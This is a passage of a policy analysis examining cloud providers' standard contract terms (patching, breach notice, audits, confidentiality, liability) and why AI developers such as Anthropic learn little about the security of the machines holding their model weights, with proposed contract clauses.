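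AWS commits to reviewing its employees' access rights at least every quarter, requiring two-factor login for remote access, and logging physical entry. It will also scan its network regularly for weaknesses and follow each one "to resolution in a timely manner". Neither AWS nor Google commits to installing security fixes within a set number of days, or to telling customers which machines still lack them.

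Microsoft comes closest to giving customers a right to ask about security. It agrees to supply its security policy and other information that a customer reasonably requests about its security practices and policies. A developer could use this clause to ask how quickly Microsoft normally repairs firmware. The clause less clearly covers the repair status of particular servers, which is a fact about machines rather than a practice or policy.

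Microsoft and Google ask the customer to agree that the provider's security is good enough. A Google customer accepts that Google's measures are appropriate to the risk to its data. Microsoft's equivalent clause covers only personal data, but Microsoft also makes the customer solely responsible for deciding whether Microsoft's security meets the customer's needs. A developer has to make that judgment largely from documents Microsoft selects.

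### What a breach notice leaves out

All three providers promise to notify customers about some breaches, but these promises have limits. Suppose that from March 1 a flaw in a provider's storage service lets one tenant read another's files. An engineer discovers the flaw on March 20 and repairs it on March 22. The service keeps access logs for 14 days, so the engineer can check back to March 6. The engineer finds no misuse in those logs, but nobody can tell whether anyone misused the flaw between March 1 and March 5.

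None of the three sets of terms requires the provider to notify the developer here, because the provider has not become aware of any access to customer data. The developer never learns that strangers could have read its weights for three weeks, so it has no reason to search its own logs or replace its keys. The provider has little commercial reason to keep logs longer, since a longer record might reveal an incident it would have to report.

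A break-in to the provider's staff systems can fall outside the notice clause too. An intruder who takes over an engineer's account might read the repair tickets and learn which racks belong to Anthropic and which firmware updates are overdue, which would be a great help in planning a theft. But the tickets are the provider's own records, not data the customer uploaded, so if the intruder goes no further, the clause doesn't require the provider to notify the customer.

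AWS's wording is unclear if the intruder does go further. AWS excludes "unsuccessful" incidents, which it defines as those without unauthorized access to customer data or to equipment that stores it. This exclusion doesn't cover an intruder who gets into a storage server but leaves no sign of having read the files. But an incident is reportable only if it involves the loss or alteration of the data itself, or access to it. AWS could therefore reasonably argue that its contract does not require it to tell a developer about this intruder, even though the developer would want to know at once.

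AWS's restriction to personal data matters even more for AI developers. Weights are mostly numbers that describe no one in particular. Models do memorize some of their training text, including facts about real people, so a developer could argue that the weights contain personal data, but the middle of a theft would be a bad time to argue about it. AWS would probably tell one of its largest customers about stolen weights anyway, to protect the relationship. But a developer that wants a right to be told would need AWS to change the contract's wording. Microsoft's definition already covers all data and software, and Google's is not limited to personal data.

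Google's trigger has a different weakness. It covers only breaches of *Google's* security on systems that Google manages or otherwise controls. If Google is using CoreWeave's machines and an intruder enters through CoreWeave's management network, lawyers could disagree about whether the incident meets that definition, even though Google accepts full liability for its subcontractors' work.

No provider commits to notifying customers of a breach within a set number of hours. The 72-hour deadline in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is for the customer, as the party responsible for the personal data, to notify a regulator. Under these contracts, the provider's duty to notify starts only when it becomes aware of the breach, so a provider that monitors badly can notify customers late without violating the contract.

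The three providers also differ in what they promise to include in a notice. Google's list is the most useful because it includes the customer's affected resources and what the customer should do. AWS will send what it is able to disclose, subject to "restrictions on disclosing the information, such as confidentiality". None of the three specifically promises separate dates for when an incident started, was discovered and was repaired.

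### Audits that consist mostly of reading

Each provider pays outside auditors to examine it at least once a year and lets customers read the results. These include SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives the results of testing the provider's stated controls. Most customers get these reports instead of inspecting the provider themselves.

AWS's contract defines a customer's audit as an instruction to AWS to carry out the audit that AWS already commissions. The customer can ask in writing for a different arrangement, but if AWS declines, the customer's remedy is to terminate the agreement. A company that has committed $110 billion to Amazon cannot realistically threaten to do that.

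Google counts reading its certificates and reports as an audit. It allows an actual inspection only if privacy law requires one, and may charge the customer for its costs. Google can object to an outside auditor who competes with it, in which case the customer can choose another or do the audit itself. Even a rival AI developer such as OpenAI could therefore apparently send its own staff, but only if a privacy law entitled it to an inspection. Concern about the security of its model weights would not be enough.

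Microsoft's audit clause is the strongest of the three. An independent, accredited firm can examine the relevant systems, facilities and documents, including those of Microsoft's subcontractors. Microsoft and the customer agree on the scope in advance, and Microsoft may not use that step to delay the audit unreasonably. The customer pays for the audit, including the time of Microsoft's staff. If the auditor finds a material failure, Microsoft must correct it promptly.

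A customer can use this clause only if it has audit requirements under data protection law that the existing reports can't reasonably satisfy. Microsoft's definition of that law covers "data security" as well as privacy, so a developer might point to its cybersecurity duty under the EU's AI Act. The argument is weak, though, because the Act does not specifically require the developer to audit its cloud provider. Banks are in a much better position, since financial law gives them and their regulators explicit audit rights.

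Customers can test their own systems more freely than their provider's. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* page allows customers to attack their own AWS setup without prior approval, for listed services. They may not assess AWS infrastructure outside their own account, or AWS services themselves, according to AWS guidance quoted in *aws security@amazon*, a thread on the company's support forum, AWS re:Post.

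### Who may repeat what they learn

A customer that obtains useful security information usually has to keep it to itself. The software company Salesforce makes AWS's *SOC 2 Report* available to its own customers, but anyone who opens it there must first accept binding confidentiality terms. Microsoft and its auditors also limit how customers may distribute their reports.

The *AWS Customer Agreement* extends confidentiality beyond reports to "the nature, content and existence of any discussions or negotiations" between AWS and the customer. The customer may not disclose this information during the agreement or for five years afterward, and may not make public statements about the agreement or its own use of the services.

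Such terms may explain why the Atlantic Council could not cite a case of a provider refusing a developer's request for information. Under AWS's standard terms, a developer could not publicly disclose whether AWS had refused its request or granted it in full. The lack of public examples is therefore poor evidence of whether providers refuse such requests. Anthropic's Jason Clinton, who said he could not discuss specific partnerships, may have been under a similar restriction.

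Customers that contract with AWS's main US company generally have to settle disputes through private arbitration, so a claim about a breach would usually produce no court records for other customers to read.

### Changes to the terms

Customers can rely less on a security promise if the provider can rewrite it. AWS can change its customer agreement at any time by posting a new version, which takes effect immediately. It has to give 90 days' notice before making adverse changes to its service level agreements, which cover matters such as uptime, but this notice period doesn't apply to the clauses on security or liability.

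AWS accepts a tighter limit in its European addendum, where it can change its security standards only if the new ones provide at least the same overall level of protection. Under a similar test in a signed agreement, Google (2023) could make a discretionary change to its data addendum only if the change was commercially reasonable, did not materially reduce security, and did not otherwise materially harm the customer's rights. These tests protect the overall level of security but not any particular control, so a provider could replace a control that a developer relied on with another that it considered equivalent.

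Microsoft keeps its data terms fixed for the length of a subscription. The main exceptions are for new features and new government requirements. If a government imposes a rule on Microsoft that doesn't apply to businesses in general, Microsoft may modify or withdraw the affected product in that country. A law requiring cloud providers to disclose their security flaws might count as such a rule.

Providers mostly use these powers for routine changes. Google's *Google Cloud Terms Change Summary* (2026) lists four updates to the main cloud terms in the first half of 2026, all about billing, product names or which services the terms cover. AWS's *Recent Changes* (2026) describes a September 2025 revision of the liability clause that added references to limits in existing law. But some changes reduce what customers learn. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice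 to 30 days* (2026), Microsoft cut the notice it gives customers before a new AI subcontractor gets access to their data from six months to 30 days. A developer that needs to inspect a subcontractor before it can access any weights would find 30 days tight.

### What a theft would cost the provider

Under standard terms, a cloud provider would pay very little if a developer's weights were stolen. AWS accepts no liability for the value of a customer's content or for lost profits, revenues or customers, which make up nearly all of what the developer would lose. The developer might recover some direct costs, such as the bill for an investigation. If the provider had to pay for the stolen weights, it would have a strong reason to patch quickly even without a disclosure clause.

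AWS also caps its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to the claim. The cap may therefore be small even for an AI developer whose total bill is enormous. Suppose a developer paid AWS $4 billion for servers and $3 million for the service that protects its encryption keys. If a flaw in the key service exposed the weights, AWS could argue that the cap is $3 million. For customers in the EU that contract with AWS's European company, neither the cap nor the exclusions protect AWS from claims of gross negligence or willful misconduct.

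A low liability cap is defensible. AWS has a very large number of customers, and one flaw could harm many of them at once. If AWS had to insure the full value of everything they store, it would have to raise prices, even for customers who store nothing valuable. But a low cap also means that the provider has only a weak financial incentive to protect a frontier developer's model weights, so the developer has more need of information about the provider's security.

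### What frontier developers may have negotiated

The largest contracts between AI developers and their cloud providers are mostly secret. Standard terms show where negotiations start, but not what Anthropic or OpenAI obtained.

The big contracts almost certainly depart from the standard terms in some ways. AWS's published agreement lets either side end it for any reason, and AWS has to give only 30 days' notice. No developer would build its business on computing that the host could cancel in a month, and Anthropic itself largely can't back out. Anthropic has also published details of its Amazon cluster, which the standard ban on public statements would forbid without AWS's permission. So the parties have negotiated, or at least granted exceptions. It is unknown whether Anthropic used any of its leverage to get patching data or inspections.

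Securities law makes some contract terms public. A company listed in the US generally has to publicly file any contract its business substantially depends on. CoreWeave, for example, has to consider this rule because it is a listed host that gets much of its revenue from a few very large customers. But a company may redact terms that are not material to investors and that it treats as confidential, and may leave out schedules that contain nothing material. Lawyers often put detailed security requirements in schedules, so a filing can disclose a deal's length and price but omit its patching requirements. The public information about Anthropic's deals is mainly their size and duration.

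CoreWeave has published seven questions that it recommends asking any AI cloud provider, itself included, before signing a contract. One asks who is responsible for model weights, another asks how long the provider takes to patch a disclosed flaw, and a third asks whether its monitoring data will flow into the customer's own security software. CoreWeave warns that renegotiating such points later "rarely goes well". The post is marketing, but the questions are good. CoreWeave answers several of them for its own service. For example, it says that separate processors isolate customers from its operational systems. It argues that a 30-day patch is useless when attackers need only hours, but gives no figure for its own patching speed.

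Negotiated contracts can also create new gaps. Lifshitz's *Beyond the Fine Print*, an article for business lawyers, warns that cloud companies that run on someone else's infrastructure often disclaim liability for what that host does. Some contracts don't even count the host as a subcontractor. A developer that rents through a chain of companies could negotiate excellent terms with the first one and still have no rights against the company whose staff handle the servers. Lifshitz adds that expensive negotiated agreements may include detailed terms for leaving a provider, which many standard agreements lack.

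### Clauses that would supply the missing information

A developer could ask for the following terms. Some have close precedents in documents the providers already use, which makes it harder for a provider to call them unworkable.

The clause on patching would give the developer the machine-by-machine data that fleet averages hide:

> Each day, the provider will list every machine that holds the developer's weights, the firmware and software versions on it, and any known flaw not yet fixed. The provider will install critical fixes within seven days of release, or within 24 hours if attackers are already using the flaw. Until a fix is installed, the developer may move its weights to machines that already have it.

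The seven-day deadline comes from AWS's own security policy for outside firms that provide professional services, which requires them to install all critical updates within seven days of release. A cloud provider might need longer for some firmware, because taking thousands of AI servers out of service is much harder than updating office computers. But AWS plainly regards a fixed deadline as a normal contract term. The daily list is a newer idea, but CoreWeave's offer to stream configuration data to customers in real time suggests that it is technically possible.

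A separate clause would deal with flaws that only the provider can see:

> Within five days of repairing a serious flaw in any component that handles the weights, the provider will tell the developer which component had the flaw, how severe it was, when attackers could first have used it, and how far back the logs go. This applies even if the provider has found no misuse.

The precedent for this clause is weak. AWS commits to maintaining public security bulletins, but not to publishing one for every serious flaw. The clause would give attackers little help because it applies only after a flaw is repaired.

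The breach clause could combine the best parts of existing terms, using Microsoft's broad definition of data and Google's list of contents:

> The provider will notify the developer within 24 hours of finding signs of unauthorized access to the weights, to any machine or network that handles them, or to staff systems that reveal where the weights are. It will give the dates of entry, discovery and repair as it learns them.

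The 24-hour limit and the coverage of staff systems go beyond all three sets of standard terms. Providers would probably object that early signs are often false alarms. A developer could accept some false alarms for the chance to replace its keys in time.

For staff access, the developer needs both a headcount and a prompt record:

> Each month, the provider will report how many people, including subcontractors, can touch or log in to the machines, and in what roles. It will send a record of each visit and login within one hour.

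AWS has already given a warranty that its European cloud is run only by staff who work for an EU company, are EU citizens or residents, and are in the EU while they work. So a hyperscaler will make binding promises about its personnel when enough customers want such promises. Google's Access Approval service lets customers approve or refuse requests from Google staff to access their data. That is better than a record of access after the fact, but it does not cover a technician who opens the server.

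The developer would also want a description of the configuration:

> At signing, the provider will list the encryption algorithms that each service uses and its settings for network separation, firmware checks, memory encryption and disk disposal. It will give 30 days' notice before weakening a setting or replacing an algorithm, except in an emergency.

Google already states in its addendum that its servers support elliptic-curve key exchange with RSA and ECDSA signatures to secure web connections. A developer would also need to know which algorithms protect storage, encryption keys and firmware. Google is also used to giving advance warning of changes, since it gives 30 days' notice of new subcontractors.

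To check all of this, the developer needs access and permission to talk:

> Once a year, and after any serious incident, an independent firm chosen by the developer may inspect the machines, records and procedures that protect the weights. The developer may share the results in confidence with regulators and outside safety evaluators.

Microsoft's audit clause would be sufficient if Microsoft removed the condition that data protection law must require the inspection. Google offers a smaller precedent for sharing the results. A customer that handles personal data for another company can ask for that company to have access to Google's SOC reports, under agreed controls.

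These duties also have to reach the companies that run the machines, and a failure has to cost something:

> The provider will put the same duties in its contracts with subcontractors. If it misses a deadline or fails to report that it has done so, the developer may stop paying for the affected machines until the provider complies.

All three hyperscalers already pass some data protection duties on to subcontractors. The payment term resembles the service credits that AWS gives customers when a service misses its uptime guarantee. But customers can usually see an outage themselves, whereas only the provider may know that a patch is late. If the contract penalized only late patching, the provider would have a reason to hide delays, so the penalty for failing to report a delay should be larger than the penalty for the delay itself.

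## Why providers withhold security information

A provider that refuses clauses like these can give five main reasons: the details would help attackers, one customer's inspection would expose other customers, separate audits for thousands of customers would be unworkable, suppliers forbid disclosure, and written disclosures invite lawsuits. Most of these are better reasons to withhold information from the public than from one customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. A provider may also refuse because its customers need computing power too badly to insist.

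### Details that help attackers

A list of the servers that hold a developer's weights and still have a known flaw would be very useful to a thief, and it is getting easier to exploit. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, a review of AI cloud providers for the research firm SemiAnalysis, call disclosure double-edged because attackers and defenders read each description of a flaw on the same day. They argue that attackers can now use freely downloadable AI models, whose safeguards are easy to get around, to turn such a description into a working attack.

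This is a very good reason not to publish details of unrepaired flaws. It still partly applies after a repair, because another provider may have the same flaw. The Atlantic Council brief notes that separately built cloud services can share weaknesses when they use the same open-source components or similar designs. If Amazon published a full account of a flaw the day after fixing it, the account could endanger model weights held by a competitor that had not yet fixed the same flaw.

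The case for keeping the same details from the developer is much weaker. The developer has more to lose from a leak than almost anyone else, and it can use the list to move its weights to safer machines. The remaining danger is that someone steals the list from the developer, which becomes more likely to happen somewhere as more customers receive one. If each customer has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking details of a flaw, the yearly chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent with five customers and over 99 percent with 500. A provider can therefore reasonably give a few frontier developers details that it would not give to every business customer. It can also leave out building names and network addresses, and identify machines by codes that mean nothing to outsiders.

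Providers already trust AI developers with other valuable secrets. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based largely on internal documents, examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It describes joint work on confidential chip designs and terms that may let the partners place engineers inside each other's companies. A provider that shares its chip plans with a developer can't easily argue that the developer is too careless to be given a list of overdue security fixes.

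SemiAnalysis's experience suggests that telling customers can also speed up repairs. Nanos and colleagues gave providers 90 days to fix reported problems. When a provider was slow, silent or hostile, they told its current and prospective customers and its investors. They say this led to a good outcome every time, and no provider took the full 90 days. This is modest evidence, because SemiAnalysis sells research on these companies and is judging its own methods. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that telling customers about an unfixed flaw mainly helps attackers.

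### Other customers on the same equipment

A provider owes confidentiality to all its tenants. An inspector who examines a shared storage system might see who else uses it, how much they store and when they are busy. This matters especially in AI, where direct competitors rent from the same providers. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave all host both Anthropic and OpenAI. An Anthropic inspector who saw thousands of OpenAI's chips suddenly become busy might learn when OpenAI had started a new training run.

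Even tools that providers build to keep customers informed can expose other customers' data. On one provider's monitoring dashboard, Nanos and colleagues found an access key that gave access to every customer's measurements. The dashboard was supposed to show each customer only its own data, but it filtered the data at the display rather than at the source.

A provider can fix that mistake and still give customers information. It can filter the data by customer before it leaves the internal system, and give each customer a key that works only for its own machines. A daily report on the 1,000 servers that hold Anthropic's weights does not need to mention other customers' servers. If a provider can't produce such a report without exposing other customers, its barriers between customers may be weak, which Anthropic would also want to know.

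Shared systems are harder to inspect. The identity service that checks Anthropic's permissions also checks those of many other customers, and nobody can examine only Anthropic's part of its code. The provider could reasonably keep the customer's own staff out and admit an independent firm, which would report its findings without naming other customers. The problem is smaller when one developer takes a whole building, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, because the only other party whose secrets an inspector might see is the owner.

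### The cost of thousands of audits

If 10,000 of a hyperscaler's customers each wanted a three-day inspection every year, about 82 inspection teams would be on site every day. The provider would have to take engineers off repairs to answer the same questions again and again, and admit thousands of strangers to its data centers. The inspections could easily make the data centers less secure.

A provider could avoid this by offering inspections only to customers whose data justifies them. The *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reports that few customers rent AI chips as infrastructure, and that most of these customers develop AI models. Inspections for ten such customers would take 30 days a year. Customers could also share one audit, as banks do.

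Inspections and security reports would cost little compared with the value of the contracts. If an inspection of Microsoft's systems cost $5 million, that would be about 0.01 percent of the $44.9 billion that Anthropic has committed to Microsoft. Microsoft's terms already require the customer to pay for audits. A daily patching report would cost something to set up but very little to send to one more customer.

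For some neoclouds, though, the setup could be an obstacle. Only a handful of those that SemiAnalysis tested had an automated system for following suppliers' security bulletins. A company that doesn't know which of its machines need patching can't tell its customers. It would first have to build an inventory, but it needs one for its own patching anyway.

Providers' better objection is that any limit on who gets special access is arbitrary. If Anthropic can inspect a site because its model weights are valuable, a drug company or a smaller AI developer may ask for the same right. A provider could set the limit by annual spending, but this would exclude a small developer whose model would be dangerous if stolen.

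### Embargoes from chip and software suppliers

An embargo is an agreement to keep a security flaw secret until a set date. A chip maker that learns of a flaw tells selected partners in confidence, and they prepare and test the repair. On the agreed date the chip maker publishes the flaw, ideally after its partners have protected their machines or are at least ready to. Nvidia runs such a program, and Nanos and colleagues advise neoclouds to join it.

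An embargo can prevent a provider from telling even a single customer under a confidentiality agreement. If the provider broke Nvidia's embargo to warn Anthropic, Nvidia could stop giving the provider early notice, and all the provider's customers would then wait longer for fixes. A confidentiality agreement between the provider and the developer helps less with this reason than with the other four, because a third party controls the information.

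Embargoes are temporary, however. Ninety days is standard, according to SemiAnalysis, though AMD recently held one security researcher to 124 days. Once an embargo ends, the provider can tell the developer exactly when it repaired each machine. An embargo also gives the provider no reason to withhold information about its own software, its staff, past break-ins or overdue fixes for public flaws.

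Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system's core, considers it a waste of time to use a private list to handle flaws that AI finds, because many people can find the same flaw at once when a new model becomes available. SemiAnalysis's contacts on security teams describe the same problem. If they are right, an embargo may keep honest customers from learning about flaws that attackers already know. The argument applies best to open-source software, since anyone can give its code to a model. Finding flaws in a chip maker's private firmware is harder, although AI may be able to do that too.

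A developer could itself ask to join a supplier's program. Nvidia might well agree, since Anthropic and OpenAI use its chips on a huge scale. Otherwise, the developer's contract with the provider could let the provider move the developer's weights to other machines without explaining why. The supplier would also have to agree to this, because an unexplained move could be a hint that a flaw exists.

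### Lawsuits and embarrassment

A provider's lawyers have reason to keep written statements about security problems short, or to avoid them, because a customer that later sued could use them as evidence. A weekly email listing 50 unrepaired servers, for example, would show that the provider knew about the danger and when. The European AWS terms do not limit claims for gross negligence, so a written admission that a repair was months late could be especially costly under them.

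US law offers some protection, but it has become unreliable. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of threats with the government or with each other. According to the Atlantic Council, Congress let the act lapse in September 2025 and then extended it only through September 2026. It is also unclear whether a routine list of late repairs would count as a sign of a threat.

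Withholding the list does not remove the evidence, however, because the provider keeps repair records for its own use and may have to produce them in a dispute. Warning a developer could even reduce what the provider owes, since a developer that moves its weights in time suffers no theft. The contract could also say that a report is not an admission of fault. This would protect the provider well against the customer that signed it, but not against shareholders or other customers, so fear of lawsuits is a better reason to avoid public statements than to withhold private reports from customers.

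Providers also want to avoid embarrassment. SemiAnalysis reported that one provider's network let it see the names of other customers' machines. In April 2026 the provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften the sentence, arguing that it could harm the brand and that engineers had fixed the problem by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected one date. Disclosure to a single customer is less likely to embarrass the provider, but that customer might still demand a lower price or take its next contract elsewhere. For the customer, being able to do so is one of the main benefits of disclosure.

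### Scarce chips and slow moves

Of these reasons, only embargoes might justify refusing to give a frontier developer a daily list of its own servers in confidence. But a provider with other buyers waiting may be able to refuse without a good reason.

AI chips have been scarce for years. Some developers waited months to rent them from the major clouds in late 2023, according to the FTC report. Microsoft and Amazon both told investors in 2024 that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted. The shortage was still severe in 2026. Muppidi and Huang quote Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, as saying in September that finding enough computing power was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress." Anthropic had earlier limited free use of its products and raised some prices because it could not serve everyone.

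Anthropic also signed most of its contracts quickly. At the end of 2025, it had $54.6 billion of computing commitments that it could not cancel, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). By September 30, 2026, its total commitments had reached $895.4 billion. The two figures may not cover the same things, but the increase is large, and a buyer in such a hurry is unlikely to delay a deal over patching reports.

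An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a new cluster would bring in $10 billion of revenue a year, and negotiating better security terms would delay it by two months. The delay would cost about $1.7 billion in revenue. Suppose also that stolen weights would cost the developer $20 billion, and the better terms would reduce the chance of theft over the life of the contract by one percentage point. The terms would be worth $200 million to the developer, far less than the delay would cost. This calculation leaves out harm to other people, such as victims of a cyberattack that used the stolen model. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore give up terms that might be well worth the delay to society.

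Scarcity does not fully explain why a provider would withhold information, because a provider in a strong position could instead charge a high price for it. If a daily report cost Amazon $1 million a year to produce and was worth $20 million to Anthropic, both would gain if Amazon sold it for $10 million. So if developers don't receive such reports, there must be another reason. Developers may be in too much of a hurry to ask, or may not value the reports highly, or the provider may fear embarrassment and setting a precedent more than it wants the fee.

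Once a developer has signed a contract, switching cloud providers is slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and 17 months later, in December 2020, a change to its public code was still labeled as part of that move, the FTC's staff found. A single code change is weak evidence of how long the whole move took. The technical obstacles are better documented. At the time of the FTC staff's report, Amazon and Google rented out their own AI chips only through their own clouds, and software written for one type of chip, such as Amazon's, needs rewriting to run on another, such as Nvidia's.

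The payment terms make leaving even harder. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage." If the $110 billion commitment to Amazon were spread evenly over ten years, it would come to $11 billion a year. If Anthropic then moved a tenth of that work to a safer host, it would have to pay the new host while still paying Amazon $1.1 billion a year for computing it no longer used.

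The CMA found similar problems across the British cloud market. Amazon and Microsoft each have 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area, and fewer than 1 percent of customers switch providers each year. The CMA attributes the low switching rate to technical differences between providers and to egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud. But it found that contracts with committed spending do not harm competition in their current form, because rival providers can profitably compete against them.

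Egress fees hardly matter to frontier developers, who are not typical cloud customers. At a hypothetical five cents per gigabyte, moving two terabytes of weights would cost $100, and moving ten petabytes of training data would cost $500,000. For a company that spends billions on computing, the hard part of switching providers is finding another hundred thousand chips and adapting its software to them.

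British regulators have not done much to change this. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) welcomed voluntary steps by Amazon and Microsoft, including an end to egress fees for British customers who switch providers. The CMA opened a formal investigation only into Microsoft's business software. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the law firm Macfarlanes called the decision not to investigate either company's cloud infrastructure a surprise. The CMA could still take formal action later, but its concerns are about choice and price, so even a tough investigation might not have given developers more security information.

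### Hosts that are also investors and rivals

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have invested in the developers they host, and all three build AI models of their own. The FTC staff found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies large ownership stakes or rights to profits, along with shares of revenue and, to varying degrees, a right to be consulted. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud.

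A developer in this position may hesitate to demand an audit for fear of losing access to computing capacity. According to Reuters, Anthropic made about $2.16 billion in sales, or 47 percent of its revenue, through Amazon's and Google's clouds in 2025. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its reliance on a few partners could "give rise to conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute." NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a related warning that the large cloud companies might favor their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity.

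Cloud providers also learn more about developers than developers learn about them. FTC staff describe cloud providers that learned about their partners' models, methods, finances and customer demand, including one whose internal documents discussed its partner's revenue forecasts. A provider that competes with a developer has less reason to be as open in return. Google trains its own models on the chips it rents to Anthropic, and a detailed description of how it secures and runs them could help a competitor that has started to plan data centers.

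But the evidence for deliberate pressure is limited. The FTC's staff removed many details from its report to protect business secrets, relied on company documents from no later than September 2024, and did not examine whether hosts withheld security information. Prospectuses list things that might go wrong, so Anthropic's warnings do not show that any host has threatened its supply. The partnerships have also become less exclusive. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time of the FTC report, but OpenAI has since made large commitments to Amazon and Oracle.

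Ownership gives the hosts little formal control over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that generally carries no votes. Mowshowitz lists Google and Amazon among these partners. After the public offering, the founders will together control 50.1 percent of votes on ordinary matters. Amazon therefore could not vote to make Anthropic drop a demand for patching data, but it could delay the next batch of chips.

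Amazon and Google partly own Anthropic, so they would also lose money if someone stole Claude's weights. This gives them a reason to protect the weights that a cloud provider without a stake would not have, and it makes Habryka's scenario, in which the host orders the theft, less plausible. Their investment gives them a much weaker reason to tell Anthropic about a weakness they have found, especially if they expect to fix it before anyone notices.

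### What developers have to bargain with

Cloud providers also need the developers. In the FTC's documents, one cloud company complained that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" at steep discounts. (GPUs are the most common type of AI chip.) So even during a severe shortage, the largest buyers got better prices than others. Another cloud company valued its partnership with a developer because the developer's name attracted customers, and at least one wanted to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

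Anthropic already spreads its work over several clouds and types of chip. Although it can't leave Amazon next month, it can give its next contract to another provider. Muppidi and Huang report that it expects more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power this year and aims to double that next year, so hosts are competing for more of its business even while existing contracts bind it. It also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's warning that many companies competing with it for computing power have far more money.

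Anthropic's bargaining position is probably strongest with neoclouds. ITPro's *Reports*, a news story from August 2026, describes a six-year, $45 billion deal with Nscale for a campus in West Virginia. The contract is worth about three times the $14.6 billion at which investors had valued Nscale earlier in the year. The campus is not due to start operating until the end of 2027, which leaves time to design in cameras, separate networks and patch reporting. Even there, Anthropic is not the biggest tenant, because Microsoft had already signed up for 1.35 gigawatts, nearly three times Anthropic's 460 megawatts.

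AI companies do seem to use some of this leverage on security. Nanos and colleagues report that security chiefs at AI labs now take part in negotiations with neoclouds. Frontier developers rent bare metal, insist on designs in which no part of the network is trusted by default, and usually give the operator only read-only access to their systems. These terms mostly limit what the host can do, rather than require it to report what it has done. That may be a sensible priority, because blocking the host from logging in to a server is safer than relying on its promise to report every login. But with these limits alone, the developer still doesn't know whether the host has repaired the server's firmware or who has opened its case.

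SemiAnalysis does not publish the terms that these security chiefs obtained, and its account covers neoclouds rather than hyperscalers. The difference matters because developers probably have the most leverage over the providers with the shortest security records. A developer can demand a patching report from a provider that depends on its contract, but that provider may be the least able to produce a reliable one. Amazon and Google have the staff and tools to produce an excellent report, but they have less need to agree to a developer's demands.

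Limited bargaining power therefore probably explains why developers accept less information than they would like, but not why they would receive none. If Anthropic or OpenAI has asked seriously and failed, the most likely reasons are that it was in a hurry to get chips and that disclosure mattered less than price and delivery dates.

### Building instead of asking

A developer could also stop renting and run its own machines. Anthropic has taken steps toward this by hiring data center experts, buying equipment, and looking at old coal plants and factories that it might convert, according to Muppidi and Huang. It also took over orders for more than 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators in a $3.4 billion deal, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).

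Whether a developer that pays for a site knows how secure it is depends on who employs the people who run the machines and who keeps the records. If Anthropic's own staff install firmware, control the management network and review the door logs, Anthropic no longer needs a host to tell it which servers are unrepaired. If a contractor does this work, Anthropic needs almost the same information as before, but from the contractor. Under Anthropic's current program, outside partners will manage the sites.

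| Part of the work | Developer's own staff run the site | Contractor runs the site | Outside information needed in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding and repair | Developer keeps the visit records | Developer needs staff numbers and prompt visit records | Vetting of visiting technicians |
| Server patching | Developer knows each repair date | Developer needs a daily list | Flaws and fixes from server and chip makers |
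| Network cards | Developer sets and checks them | Developer needs the settings and firmware versions | Flaws and fixes from the card maker |
| Models sold through other clouds | No change | No change | Everything a tenant needs today |

Even a developer with its own staff depends on what its suppliers tell it. Many AI servers contain Nvidia network cards that have their own processor, memory and operating system. Nanos and colleagues explain that an intruder's changes to the card can survive erasing and reinstalling the server. In Nvidia's default setting, the card trusts whoever administers the server. This is most dangerous when a provider rents the server to strangers, but an intruder who takes over a server on a private site could exploit it too. An owner can choose a stricter setting and reinstall the card's software. But the owner still has to rely on Nvidia to report flaws in the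 firmware, and may have to wait for an embargo to end before learning about them.

A developer that owns its equipment deals directly with these suppliers, so it can write security duties into purchase contracts, ask for early notice of flaws, and refuse equipment that arrives without the right documents. When a developer rents, the host buys the equipment and decides how much of this protection to pass on.

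The disadvantage of owning a site is that the developer takes over work that hyperscalers have far more experience doing. Amazon and Google have large teams that patch machines, replace parts and watch for intruders. A new operator would have complete records of its mistakes, but it might make more mistakes than a hyperscaler would. Owning a site is a good substitute for transparency only if the developer can run it about as well as the previous provider did.

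Building a site also takes years, and developers will keep renting in the meantime. Anthropic's commitments to the three hyperscalers and SpaceX run through 2036. As long as Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, copies of its weights will probably stay on machines those companies control. A developer can gain the most from its own site by keeping its unreleased models there. These are often its most capable models, and it does not need to put them in anyone else's cloud to sell them.

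## Audit reports and certifications

As long as developers rent their computing, they will learn most of what they know about a host's security from outside auditors' reports, which the hyperscalers' contracts offer in place of an inspection. A host with no reports is a riskier choice than a host with several. But an auditor mostly checks whether the provider followed its own procedures during some past period, while the developer wants to know whether particular machines are secure today.

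### Inside a SOC 2 report

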